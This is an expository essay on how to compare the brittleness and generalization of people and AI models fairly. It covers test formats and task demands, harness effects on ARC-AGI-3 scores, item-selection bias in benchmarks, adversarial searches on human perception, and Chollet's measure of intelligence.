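Sometimes a fair comparison needs different tasks. To study how animals and people learn from rewards, researchers give rats water, children stickers and adults money, because rats have no use for money. Vision researchers have let networks select their own image patches instead of using patches selected for people. This guideline is the most debatable, since different tasks may not measure the same ability.

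### Training for one side only

Lakretz and colleagues (2022) found that people did better than language models at matching verbs to their subjects in difficult nested sentences. That result was reversed once both people and models had some preparation. In "The keys that the man holds are heavy", one clause sits inside another, and "are" has to agree with "keys" although "man" is closer. A second nested clause makes this harder, as in "The keys that the man whom the women know holds are heavy".

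*Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes how Andrew Lampinen then compared the preparation given to the people and the models. The people had received detailed instructions, training and feedback, while the models had been tested with none of these, which is called zero-shot testing. Lampinen put a few examples in the models' prompts in place of the people's training. With these examples, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than any the people had faced.

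The models' weights did not change, and a few examples can hardly teach the rules of English agreement from nothing, so the models must already have had most of the ability. The examples may have indicated what kind of text to continue. Ordinary writers also lose track of the subject in tangled sentences, so a wrong verb can be a reasonable prediction of what comes next in real text, but it stops being reasonable once the examples contain only correct sentences.

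Lampinen matched people and language models on preparation for the test, but not on prior experience. A language model has read far more sentences than any person, so we can't conclude from the result which of them learns grammar better from the same amount of language. Another way to match preparation is to test people without training or feedback. Their scores would show how much of the original human lead came from practice.

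Misunderstood instructions can look like a limited ability in other tests too. In an n-back task, the participant says whether the current item matches the one shown n steps earlier. GPT-3.5 did worse as n increased, and one group of researchers concluded that it had a limited working memory, as people do. Hu and Lewis, in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, point out that a model may also score badly because it has not understood the task.

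### Harder formats for the same ability

Psychologists call such extra difficulties "task demands". Young children often fail a complicated version of a test but pass a simpler one. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested whether weaker language models show the same pattern. They gave 13 open models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), two versions of each of four tests.

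| Ability | More demanding version | Less demanding version |
|---|---|---|
| Analogies between digits | Write the missing digits | Compare the probabilities of listed answers |
| Trick questions | Write the answer | Compare the right answer with the tempting one |
| Predicting a word | Answer a question about which word comes next | Measure the word's probability directly |
| Grammar | Say which of two sentences is more correct | Compare the probabilities of the two sentences |

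In one trick question, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but the tempting answer is $3.

Models generally did better on the less demanding versions, and the gap tended to be smaller for larger models. For three of the tests, Hu and Frank measured the gap in log odds, the logits used earlier for the OOD score. For example, a small model that scored 80% on the easy version and 50% on the hard one would have a gap of 1.39, while a large model that scored 95% and 90% would have a gap of 0.75. The relationship with size was statistically significant for every test except the trick questions, though barely so for grammar. It did not hold for every family of models. In Pythia, for example, the gap on several tests stayed about the same at all sizes.

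The researchers also tested a 7-billion-parameter model at ten stages of its training. On analogies and word prediction, the model showed its ability earlier in training when the test was less demanding. A researcher who used only the harder versions would have concluded that the model acquired the same skill later.

Guessing may explain part of the gap. A model can get half the trick questions right by guessing between two answers, but it will almost never guess the correct price when it has to write one. The grammar test is stronger evidence that a test's format can hide what a model has learned, because guessing gives 50% in both versions. Models from the Pythia and OLMo families scored close to chance when asked which sentence was better, although they generally assigned a higher probability to the correct one.

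Nearly all commercial chatbots are trained to follow instructions, but none of these models had been. Current chatbots would probably have much less trouble with the questions themselves. Hu and Frank also mention experiments in which the format had the opposite effect, and models did better at writing answers than at choosing them, perhaps because the wrong options had been designed to mislead.

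### Asking for a judgment or reading a probability

A dispute about language models' grasp of grammar centres on the test format. Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked three models whether sentences were grammatical and reported low accuracy, unstable answers and a bias towards saying yes. Jennifer Hu and a different group of colleagues (2024) turned the same materials into minimal pairs like those in the BabyLM Challenge. They compared the probabilities that models gave to the two sentences in each pair and concluded that models agree with human judgments on key constructions. Hu and Frank also used these pairs for the grammar test in their work on task demands.

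The argument for using probabilities is that a language model learns to predict text. To answer a question about grammar, it also has to understand the question and put its answer in the right form. A child can likewise recognise a well-formed sentence without being able to explain the rule.

The argument for asking models questions directly is that people have to answer questions too. Nobody can read sentence probabilities from a person's head, so a model scored on them is tested differently from the people it is compared with. Using minimal pairs may also favour the models.

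A model's probabilities are better evidence of what it has learned about grammar, while its answers are better evidence of what a user will get. A model that changes its verdict when someone repeats the question is brittle in use, whatever its probabilities are. To compare a model with people, researchers could ask both for judgments, with the same instructions and examples. They could also compare them without asking either any questions, for instance by comparing the model's probabilities with how long people take to read each sentence.

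### One model, two scores

A model's score can also depend on its harness, the software that passes information between the model and the test. The harness affected results on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of 135 small puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. Players see a grid of coloured cells and have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. According to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the designers left out words, numbers and recognisable objects such as keys, so players can't rely on the kind of clue that helped people so much in Dubey and colleagues' game.

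ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from September 2026 with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and the model selects which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter uses memory features designed by the model's developer. For Astra, these features preserve hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condense long histories. The table gives scores on 55 non-public games at several reasoning levels.

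| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best-known figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different reasoning settings. At the same setting, changing the harness changed the score by 36 points at maximum effort and 80 points at low effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a worse mismatch. Many reports, including one of TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol had used the Standard harness.

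Two months earlier, OpenAI had complained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and short notes, but not the thinking behind them, and the oldest moves disappeared once the record became too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history, the score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an obvious interest in this result, but ARC Prize's own figures for Astra point the same way.

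The Provider Adapter seems closer to the human conditions because people don't lose their train of thought every time they press a key, although it may preserve more than a person would remember. ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for comparing companies' models under equal conditions, and believes that a future general intelligence should be able to manage with it. To limit people in the same way, researchers could have a new player make each move, with only a record of earlier moves and the previous players' notes. Astra was brittle to a change in its memory, but without such a test we don't know whether people would be less so.

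A harness can also contain part of the solution. ARC Prize had researchers build harnesses around three public games and then tried them on the others. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another. ARC Prize concludes that scores from specially built harnesses partly measure the designers' intelligence. Preserving a model's own reasoning doesn't raise this problem, because it adds no advice about the games.

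In another setup, Astra could run code, and it wrote a maze solver and a program to predict where guards would move. The human players had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. A fair test of people with tools would give them at least paper to write on.

### How the human players were tested

Nearly 500 members of the public played the ARC-AGI-3 games at a test centre in San Francisco. They came for 90 minutes, had one attempt at each game and received $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game they finished. Staff asked them to wrap up after 20 minutes on a game, and they had to stop at 30. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, people and models got the same short prompt and a list of the available actions, and neither was told that this was an ARC test. The model's prompt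 begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win."

People saw coloured shapes on a screen, while the models received the same information as text. ARC Prize argues that this can't be what held the models back, since Opus 4.6 nearly mastered a game through the same text format with the Duke harness. That result shows the format was no obstacle in that game, but it may still have hurt the models in others.

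*How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) gave participants a tutorial on the controls and a practice game. The instructions told them that the goal was unknown and that they would need to experiment to infer it. Participants also had to think aloud, with detailed commentary prioritized over speed. Comparing them with a model that had only the short prompt would repeat the mismatch that Lampinen found.

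ARC Prize's statement that people can solve 100% of the games is also easy to misread. It means that at least two people finished each game, usually out of about ten who tried. In the published results for the 25 public games, which are the easier ones, people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. The models' percentages measure something else, as The Decoder notes. For each level a model completes, the score is

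level score = (h / a)²

where a is the number of actions the model took and h is the median number among people who completed the level. There is a cap for levels where the model beats the human figure. A model that needs twice as many actions as people gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more.

OpenAI estimates from the published logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games by this measure. By that estimate, GPT-5.6 Sol was about 35 points behind the average tester with the official harness and 10 points behind with its reasoning preserved, so most of the apparent gap came from the setup.

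With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page, quotes ARC Prize as calling this "effectively reaching human parity". But the score counts only actions, not the thinking between them. People had limited time and earned their bonus for finishing, regardless of how many actions they took, so they had reason to try things quickly. They might have used fewer actions if the researchers had paid them to. However, the human baseline, h, leaves out everyone who failed a level, so the typical tester did worse than it suggests.

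Practice before the test is harder to match. The human players had not seen these games, though many had surely played others. ARC Prize suspects that models had been trained extensively for its two earlier collections of puzzles. Gemini 3 used the correct number code for the colours in one of them, although the prompt did not include it. ARC Prize therefore designed the private ARC-AGI-3 games to be unlike the public ones, but outsiders can't check what similar games a company may have used in training.

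### When does an excuse stop working?

If researchers can blame every failure on the test, no failure counts as evidence against a model. Firestone replies that some differences remain after reasonable allowances, as Nim's did. For machines, he cites a 2018 experiment in which Kim, Ricci and Serre trained nine image networks on simple drawings of shapes. The networks learned to tell whether two shapes touched or whether one was inside the other, but they stayed at or near chance when they had to say whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was not reliably above chance after a million.

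None of the three guidelines explains this failure away. Giving the networks human limits would not help them, since people did well. People and networks chose from the same two answers. The drawings were plain and not obviously tailored to people, and even ducklings can manage similar tasks. Firestone concludes that these networks differed from people in more than their test conditions. He does not extend this to all possible networks, and mentions another team's inefficient brute-force solution. The result is now out of date, and Astra's success at working out the rules of unfamiliar games shows that we can learn little from it about current systems.

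Millière and Rathkopf restrict what can count as an excuse. They call anything that lowers performance without being part of the tested ability an auxiliary factor, and describe three kinds:

- Task demands, such as having to answer a question about grammar instead of just predicting a sentence.
- Limits on computation during the test. One experimental model had to fill the gap in a sentence about glow sticks that did not fit into jars. It preferred the wrong word after a few internal steps and the right one after more, with the same weights and the same question.
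- Interference from another process inside the model. In one small network that learned a form of addition, a general method had already developed, but memorised answers still got in its way.

A task demand excuses a failure only if it makes performance worse and is separate from the ability being tested. The cause of the failure should also lie in parts of the system that don't produce its successes. These conditions make the excuse testable. If counting prevents a model from solving analogies with shuffled alphabets, help with counting should remove the failure, and other kinds of help should not. Millière and Rathkopf find the counting explanation plausible, but the experiment with computer code did not settle whether it is correct.

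The conditions don't settle every case, because people can disagree about what the ability includes. If ARC-AGI-3 measures only how well a player infers rules, losing earlier reasoning is an auxiliary problem. If it also measures how well a player decides what to remember, the Standard harness tests part of the ability.

Further training is another doubtful case, because it shows what a design can learn, not whether the network already had the ability when it failed. Many image networks classify a cat with elephant skin as an elephant, but they learn to use shape when researchers train them on pictures with misleading textures. Firestone treats this as evidence that the networks could have used shape all along. But the training changed the networks, and by the same reasoning we could excuse the networks of 2018 that failed on noise, since they also did well after training on it.

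Millière and Rathkopf consider looking inside a model the most direct way to find out whether an auxiliary factor caused a failure, but outsiders often lack the access this requires. Even Hu and Frank's simpler method needs the probabilities of individual tokens, so they had to leave out models available only through a company's interface. With those models, researchers have to change one feature of the test at a time and see whether the failure disappears, much as psychologists do with infants.

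## Does it matter whose failures a test was built to find?

A test that gives everyone the same instructions, time and tools can still favour one side if researchers chose its items by looking at the other side's mistakes. Suppose systems A and B each attempt the same 1,000 items and fail 100. Their failures are unrelated, so only about ten items are failed by both. The systems are equally reliable, but their scores depend on which items go into the test.

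| Items in the test | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 90% | 90% |
| The 100 that A fails | 0% | 90% |
| The 100 that B fails | 90% | 0% |
| The 900 that A solves | 100% | 90% |

The effect is smaller if A and B tend to fail on the same items. When both have the same overall accuracy, it follows from the definition of error consistency (κ) that

B's score on A's failures = overall accuracy × (1 − κ)

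Suppose two people and a model are each 90% accurate, with the average κ values from the noisy pictures in Bern, 0.36 between people and 0.13 between people and models. On a test made only of the pictures one person got wrong, the other person would score 58% and the model 78%. The model would look more robust than the second person, although both make the same number of mistakes overall.

### The smallest patch that people recognise

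This effect is at the centre of a dispute about how people and networks recognise small pieces of pictures. In *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*, Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016) showed people photographs and kept cropping them or lowering their resolution, by 20% at a time. A patch was minimal if at least half of the people recognised it but fewer than half recognised each of its reduced versions. The recognition gap is the difference between the recognition rates for a minimal patch and its reduced version. If 90% of people recognise the patch and 20% recognise the reduced version, the gap is 0.7.

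People's average gap was 0.71, compared with 0.14 for computer vision models on the same patches. Ullman and colleagues concluded that human vision uses features and processes that are critical for recognition and that these models lacked.

But they had picked the patches at which people's recognition collapsed. They also averaged only over minimal patches that more than 65% of people recognised and reduced versions that fewer than 20% recognised, as they told Funke, Borowski and colleagues (*Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, 2020). These limits guaranteed a gap of at least 0.45 for people but did not guarantee any gap for the models.

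Funke and colleagues therefore let a network select its own patches. They used BagNet-33, an image classifier that can handle pieces as small as 33 by 33 pixels. At each step, their program kept the reduced version that the network classified best. It stopped when every further reduction put the network's probability for the right answer below 50%. On Ullman and colleagues' pictures, the network's average gap was 0.99, and its gap on ImageNet photographs was also large. Fonaryov and Lindenbaum (2020), in *On the Minimal Recognizable Image Patch*, also found sharp drops with machine versions of minimal patches.

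The figure of 0.99 comes from very few pictures. The network recognised only three of the nine usable originals well enough to start the search, and about 60% of the 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The two gaps also measure different things, because the human gap is a difference between shares of people and the network's is a difference between its own probabilities. Networks often give probabilities close to 0 or 1 even when they have little reason to be sure. So we can't conclude that the network's recognition collapses more sharply than people's, but the result does undermine the claim that only people lose recognition abruptly.

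Srivastava, Ben-Yosef and Boix (2019), in *Minimal Images in Deep Neural Networks*, had already searched for image regions on which networks are fragile. They took 500 ImageNet photographs, had networks classify every square region of a given size, and checked whether a tiny change to the region, hardly visible to people, made a right answer wrong or a wrong one right. Shrinking the region by two pixels could change whether the network ResNet was right in almost 8% of small regions, and in almost 2% of regions that covered most of the photograph.

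These are rates over all regions, so they are better evidence of brittleness than a score on selected failures. We have no equivalent rates for people, because Srivastava and colleagues considered the same search far too slow for human participants. A photograph of 500 by 375 pixels contains 127,500 different squares of 75 by 75 pixels. A person who judged one square a second would need 35 hours, and would soon recognise the object from squares they had already seen.

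Researchers still select patches based on what people can recognize. *Human-AI Divergence in Ego-centric Action Recognition under Spatial and Spatiotemporal Manipulations* (2026) applies this method to videos of everyday actions. The method is a reasonable way to find out what information people need. To find out whether models lose recognition just as suddenly, researchers would also have to select patches based on what the models can recognize.

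### Filters that favour one side

Dan Hendrycks, who co-created ImageNet-C, and other colleagues built ImageNet-A from unaltered photographs that a ResNet-50 classifier had got wrong. ResNet-50 therefore scores almost zero on it, which doesn't tell us how often it fails on ordinary photographs. Other networks of the time also did very badly, which is more informative because the researchers had not used their mistakes to choose the pictures. These networks evidently shared many of ResNet-50's weaknesses. Models trained on web-scale data have since classified most of the pictures correctly.

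The ARC Prize Foundation filtered ARC-AGI-2, its collection of coloured-grid puzzles, by human success instead, keeping only tasks that at least two people had solved. When it released the collection in March 2025, leading models solved a few percent of the tasks, but by early 2026 the best ones solved most of them. The low scores at launch showed that models failed at many tasks some people could do. The test couldn't measure how often the reverse was true, because the filter had removed any tasks that models could do and people couldn't.

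As with ARC-AGI-3, a task can pass this filter even if most people fail it. If ten people each have a one-in-five chance of solving a task, there is a 62% chance that at least two of them will. A comparable filter for machines would keep every task that at least two of ten different models solved.

Sorting items by difficulty can have the same effect as filtering them. *CIFAR10 to Compare Visual Recognition Performance between Deep Neural Networks and Humans* (2018) grouped small pictures by how well people recognised them. Networks did better than people on the hard pictures and worse on the easy ones. The paper presents this as a sign of different strengths, but sorting alone can produce the pattern. In the invented example, neither A nor B is better overall, yet B beats A on the items that A fails and loses on the items that A solves.

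Researchers can also favour people without using human scores, by choosing changes that they themselves think are unimportant. Funke and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to tell closed outlines from open ones. It got 99.95% right on new pictures of the same kind, while people got 88% right after seeing each picture for a tenth of a second. The researchers then tried 15 variations, and the network did little better than chance on several that changed the width or colour of the lines. They wrote that people would do well on all 15 but reported human results for only one, white lines, on which people scored 91%. That result supports their claim well for white lines, but they only assumed it for the other 14 variations.

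### Searching for failures in people

Researchers usually find pictures that fool a network by using their complete access to it. They can calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the network's answer, make the most damaging change, and repeat this hundreds of times. Nobody can do this with a brain, so people could have similar failures that nobody has been able to search for properly.

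Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used networks as stand-ins for human vision. Some were ordinary, and others were "robustified", meaning trained on altered pictures to resist small changes. The researchers used each network to find damaging alterations, then showed the altered pictures to people. The 119 participants, recruited online, saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose from nine animal categories.

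The researchers limited the size of each alteration. A picture consisted of 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1, and the size was the square root of the sum of the squared changes:

size = √(d₁² + d₂² + … + d₁₅₀₅₂₈²)

Here each d is the change to one number. By this measure, two ImageNet photographs typically differ by about 130, and random changes of up to 30 hardly affect what people see. A change of size 30 shifts each number by roughly 0.08.

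Alterations found with ordinary networks had little effect on people, even at size 30. When alterations of that size were found with the best robustified network, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. When the researchers aimed for a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with the 11% expected from guessing. The disruption was about equally strong at viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so it did not depend on the very brief displays that Elsayed and colleagues used.

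These answers may not have been mistakes. Gaziv and colleagues counted any answer that differed from the original photograph's category as an error. But if nine out of ten people no longer see a dog in an altered picture of a dog, perhaps the picture no longer shows one. In that case the right answer has changed, and people aren't brittle by the definition used here. Still, the experiment shows that human perception is much less stable around ordinary photographs than tests with random changes had suggested.

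Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, searched for weaknesses in how people make choices. They trained a network to predict human behaviour in simple tasks, trained a second program to influence the predicted choices, and then tested that program on new people. In one task, 157 people repeatedly chose between two squares. The program decided when each square would give a reward but had to assign the same number of rewards to both. People chose the square the program was steering them towards 70% of the time, whereas equal rewards might lead us to expect 50%.

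In a second task, people had to press a key for common shapes and do nothing for rare ones. The program could change only the timing of the rare shapes. Its changes raised the average number of errors in 350 trials from 9.5 to 11.7, or from 2.7% to 3.3%. These were clear mistakes, unlike a preference for a square that had seemed to pay well, but the increase was small. Unlike in the first task, the program received no information about how a person was responding. That may have limited its success, though the two tasks differ too much to be sure.

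The program for the first task worked best against the kind of learner it was trained on. The version trained on human behaviour got the network that imitated people to choose the preferred square 76% of the time, but it reached only 55% against a standard learning algorithm. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained a version against that algorithm, and it reached 73% against the algorithm but only 58% against the network. A researcher who tested both learners with just one version would therefore make the learner it was trained on look more vulnerable.

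### What selection doesn't explain

The difficulty of searching for people's failures does not fully explain why people seem robust. Gaziv and colleagues tested each set of altered pictures on a second network of the same type, trained separately from the one that had guided the search. Alterations found using ordinary networks strongly affected the second network but barely affected people. The search had not used the second network, so the researchers had not simply selected its failures, although the two networks probably shared many weaknesses.

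People also did better than the robustified networks, which matched human vision most closely in the experiment. People typically needed alterations about twice as large to make as many errors as the second robustified network. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* likewise reports that alterations that influence people affect machines far more.

These comparisons still favour people somewhat, because a network guided every search for alterations. A better model of human vision might find smaller alterations that work on people, and Gaziv and colleagues treat their results as a lower limit on how easily human perception can be changed. The factor of two applies to one family of networks from 2023, not to current models that combine pictures and text. Even so, ordinary networks' sensitivity to changes that people barely notice is a real difference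 between networks and people, not a selection effect.

### What a symmetrical test would require

Researchers would first need to choose a pool of items without knowing how people or models do on them, and report both groups' scores on the whole pool. If failures are too rare to study, researchers could use the same rule to make two harder sets, one from items that a group of people failed and one from items that a group of models failed. They should then give both sets to new people and new models. Using new participants prevents careless slips from counting twice, since someone who pressed the wrong button once would probably get the item right the next time.

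For altered pictures, the search for human failures and the search for model failures need the same limit on the size of the change, the same number of attempts and the same kind of access. Nobody can inspect all the connections in a person's brain, so the fairest option is to let both searches use only the answers. If the search on a model may use 10,000 answers, the search on people should also get 10,000, for example 100 from each of 100 people. Such a test would probably make networks look less fragile than a search with complete access does.

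The choice of models matters as much as the choice of items. The networks that failed at same-different judgments in Firestone's example had no more than six layers. Funke and colleagues took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and trained it on each of the 23 puzzles that experiment was based on, using 28,000 pictures per puzzle. It scored above 90% on all of them, including the same-different ones.

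Finally, the right answers must come from something other than the judgments being tested, such as the object that was in front of the camera or the rule that generated a puzzle. For heavily altered pictures, a separate group of people with unlimited time could decide whether the original object is still there. Researchers should leave out pictures on which this group can't agree. Otherwise, for the same alteration, they could count a model's changed answer as wrong but people's changed answers as right.

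## Can brittleness be compared without matching experience?

However carefully researchers choose the items, people and models still come to a test with different pasts. One could conclude that nobody can compare their brittleness at all:

1. What a system does in a test depends on the learner (its inherited structure and its way of learning), on its experience and on the test conditions.
2. A person's experience differs from a model's, and nobody has measured it.
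3. Therefore, if the person and the model behave differently, we can't attribute the difference to the learner.

This argument rules out some comparisons, but fewer than it seems to.

### What the argument rules out

Behaviour depends on all three factors. In 2018, networks of nearly the same design failed or succeeded on noisy pictures depending on whether they had trained on that noise. But the factors also interact, so there may be no single answer to how much of a score comes from the learner. Suppose learner A scores 40% after a little training and 90% after a lot, while learner B scores 60% and 70%. B does better if both have had a little training, but A does better if both have had a lot. Even a perfectly matched comparison therefore holds only for the amount and kind of experience it matched.

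We rarely need a full list of what a person has experienced, which nobody could compile anyway. It is often enough to know an upper limit on that experience, or whether the person or the machine had more. For example, a current language model has clearly been exposed to more language than any five-year-old, so we don't need a record of a particular child. With pictures, we often don't know which had more, because the answer depends on the unit we count.

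The conclusion follows only if the difference in experience could have produced the difference in results. If researchers can show that experience favored the learner that did worse, or had no effect on the test, they can look for another cause without matching experience. The argument also applies only to claims about the learner, and people who call a model brittle are often making a different kind of claim.

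### Four different claims

| Claim | Must researchers match experience? | What else do they need? |
|---|---|---|
| This system fails here | No | Reliable answers and, for a failure rate, items that nobody chose because the system fails on them |
| It will fail under the next change | No, but they should know what the system trained on | Tests with several kinds of change, including some that its developers did not prepare for |
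| Its way of learning is brittle | Yes, unless they can show that the unmatched experience doesn't explain the result | Comparable test conditions and results from more than one training set |
| It is less intelligent | Yes, including inherited knowledge | An agreed range of tasks and an agreed level of skill |

Someone who only wants to use a system cares whether it works, so on this deployment view a failure counts whatever its cause. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, mentions an attack in which a sticker on a stop sign could make an automated car mistake it for a speed limit sign. People have had more experience with stickers, but that doesn't make the mistake any less dangerous for the passengers. Ilievski and colleagues take a similar view of teams of people and AI systems. They think the results of generalization have to fit human concepts in these teams, but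 the process doesn't.

An employer choosing between a person and a model should compare them with all their experience included. The person's experience is part of what the employer pays for, so matching the two on experience would make the comparison less useful.

The deployment view is not enough once conditions change. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, accepts skill at a task as the right measure only if we want the system to do nothing beyond the task as originally specified. As a warning, he cites OpenAI Five, a program that played a restricted version of the video game *Dota 2*. It had trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. Within days of its public release, players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably. Today's models are much more general than OpenAI Five, but a high score on a familiar test can still mislead us about how they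 will do on the next one.

Knowing what both the system and its developers had already encountered helps predict such failures. Chollet calls the ability to handle situations that are new to the system system-centric generalization, and the ability to handle those that are also new to the developer developer-aware generalization. If an engineer studies 1,000 pictures and writes rules for sorting them, the pictures are new to the program, but sorting them correctly doesn't show that it can handle situations the engineer didn't anticipate. Chollet applies the same idea to people, with evolution as the developer. People today cope with situations that none of their ancestors met.

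### Chollet's formula

Chollet wants to control for priors and experience because developers can otherwise make a system more skilled by giving it more knowledge or training data, without improving its ability to generalize. A simple program could store a huge number of situations from a video game, each with the right move, and respond to a new situation with the move stored for the most similar one. With enough stored situations, it would play very well, although it could hardly generalize. He therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. By this definition, if two systems start with similar knowledge and practise unfamiliar tasks for the same time, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent.

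His formula, slightly simplified in notation, is

intelligence = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ p × GD / (P + E)]

In the definitions below, the "solution" is the shortest program that does well enough on the test.

- ω is the value we place on solving the task.
- θ is the level of skill that counts as solving it.
- p is the probability of a particular course of training. The sum (Σ) includes only courses that bring the system up to θ, so a system that often fails to learn gets a lower score.
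- GD is the generalization difficulty. It is the share of the solution that is still missing if one has both the system's starting state and the shortest program that does perfectly in training.
- P stands for priors, the share of the solution that the starting state already contains.
- E stands for experience, the relevant new information that the system receives in training, divided by the length of the solution. Repetition adds nothing once the system has learned something, but it does count for a slow learner that still needs it.

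Suppose the solution is 1,000 bits long. The system starts with 200 of them, so P is 0.2, and training supplies another 500, so E is 0.5. If the remaining 300 bits are in neither the starting state nor the shortest training program, GD is 0.3. The fraction is 0.3 / (0.2 + 0.5), or about 0.43. A slower learner that has to receive the same 500 bits twice has an E of 1, so its fraction is 0.25.

Nobody can calculate this formula for a person, because P would require a complete description of what the person's brain contains before the task, and E would require knowing how much of each experience was relevant and new to them. The formula can in principle compare systems with different priors, since it measures priors and experience on the same scale, but Chollet concedes that fully quantifying prior knowledge would be "generally impractical".

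Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, makes the more basic objection that no computer program can calculate the length of the shortest program for every possible output, or even estimate it to within a fixed error, so the formula's terms can't be computed for machines either. The fraction that defines GD also depends on the programming language. If the numerator is 1 and the denominator is 100, GD is 0.01. In a language where both lengths are a million greater, it is 1,000,001 / 1,000,100, or almost 1. Gurevich thinks the formula can still serve as inspiration, because he doesn't believe the rest of Chollet's approach depends on it.

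Chollet recommends comparing only systems that have similar priors and can learn the same tasks to the same level. The more intelligent system is then the one that needs less experience to reach that level. He designed the original ARC, a collection of 1,000 coloured-grid puzzles, with this in mind. Each puzzle has its own rule and comes with about three solved examples. The puzzles assume only basic knowledge of objects, goals, numbers and geometry, which some psychologists think people are born with or acquire very early.

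This limits the role of experience without measuring it. Adults have still spent decades using their knowledge of objects and numbers. Chollet did not expect practice on the public puzzles to improve people's scores, but he said this needed testing. The control has become weaker for models. ARC Prize's July 2026 page on Claude Opus 5 reports a score of 97.5% on the original type of puzzle, but ARC Prize suspects that developers trained models extensively for its earlier collections. The score is therefore good evidence of skill but weaker evidence of efficient learning.

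Even with perfect measurements, we would still have to choose which tasks to value. Chollet thinks tasks relevant to people are the only range we can meaningfully assess at present. Millière and Rathkopf agree that research has to begin with human abilities, but they don't think a machine's ability has to resemble the human one to count as an ability. If we give no value to tasks that people don't care about, "less intelligent" means roughly "less efficient at learning what people value".

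### When the less experienced side does better

Researchers can sometimes avoid these measurements with an a fortiori argument, which shows that a conclusion holds even under conditions that work against it. If the side with less relevant experience does better, more experience can't explain its lead.

Write A(e) for the score that learner A would get with an amount of experience e, and B(e) for learner B. A has the smaller amount, a, and B has the larger amount, b, but A does better, so A(a) > B(b). If B would not have done better with less experience, then B(b) ≥ B(a), and therefore

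A(a) > B(b) ≥ B(a)

A would still have won if both had had only the smaller amount of experience. This assumes that more experience doesn't make B perform worse.

The chicks recognised their object in front of new backgrounds despite having seen far less than the artificial agents with pretrained visual systems, and there was no sign that the agents failed because of their extra experience. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* (Bastos and Taylor, 2020) describes ducklings that had imprinted on two identical objects and later preferred new pairs of identical objects to pairs of different ones. The image network that solved same-different puzzles had trained on far more pictures than the ducklings had seen. The tasks were different, but the ducklings didn't need that much visual experience, and inherited structure is a more likely explanation for their success.

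The same reasoning applies to some human results. The adolescents in Bern recognised smeared pictures better than the largest model did, although they had seen fewer images, however the images are counted. The number of images therefore can't explain their lead, though they may have had more useful kinds of experience.

The assumption that experience doesn't hurt performance fails when old knowledge gets in the way. Millière and Rathkopf mention a bilingual child who struggles with a vocabulary test in one language because words from the other interfere. A child who speaks only one language might do better despite less total exposure to language, but this wouldn't show that they were better at learning words. The reversed bicycle may be a similar case, where people who have never cycled have an advantage.

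When we compare experience, we also have to count what a method's developer knew, as a task described by Chollet shows. People are good at finding the shortest route through a small number of points, but they are bad at finding the longest, and do worse than a very simple method that always goes to the farthest point next. The method itself has no experience, so by the a fortiori argument, experience couldn't explain its lead. But the person who invented it understood the task, and if we ignore that knowledge, any hand-written rule that beats people will look like a better learner.

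It can also be unclear which side had less relevant experience. On LAION-C's sticker-covered pictures, the students had a lifetime of varied experience, but some of the models had practised filling in hidden patches. Each side had more of one kind of experience, so the argument doesn't apply.

If the side with more experience is a network, researchers can test the assumption by training a copy on less data and checking whether it does worse. They can't do this with a person. The argument also doesn't work when the more experienced side does better, because experience may explain the whole lead.

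### Varying what nobody can match

When animal psychologists cannot match a condition across species, they can vary it instead. Nobody can make a fish exactly as hungry as a rat, but one can test fish at many levels of hunger. If they fail at every level, hunger is unlikely to be the reason. The psychologist M. E. Bitterman called this control by systematic variation. *Are There Differences in “Intelligence” Between Nonhuman Species?* (Colombo and Scarf, 2020) quotes a 1965 passage in which Bitterman considers why fish did not improve with practice at tasks where the rewarded choice kept changing. The fish may have lacked the ability, or the cause may have been a contextual variable, such as what they had to see or do, how hungry they were, or how much they liked the reward.

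Experiments with pigeons show how much such variables can matter. The bird sees a sample, such as a circle, and then chooses the matching picture from two others. To find out whether it has learned the general idea of matching, researchers test it with new pictures. Monkeys passed this test after training with two pictures and touching the sample once, but pigeons had often failed it.

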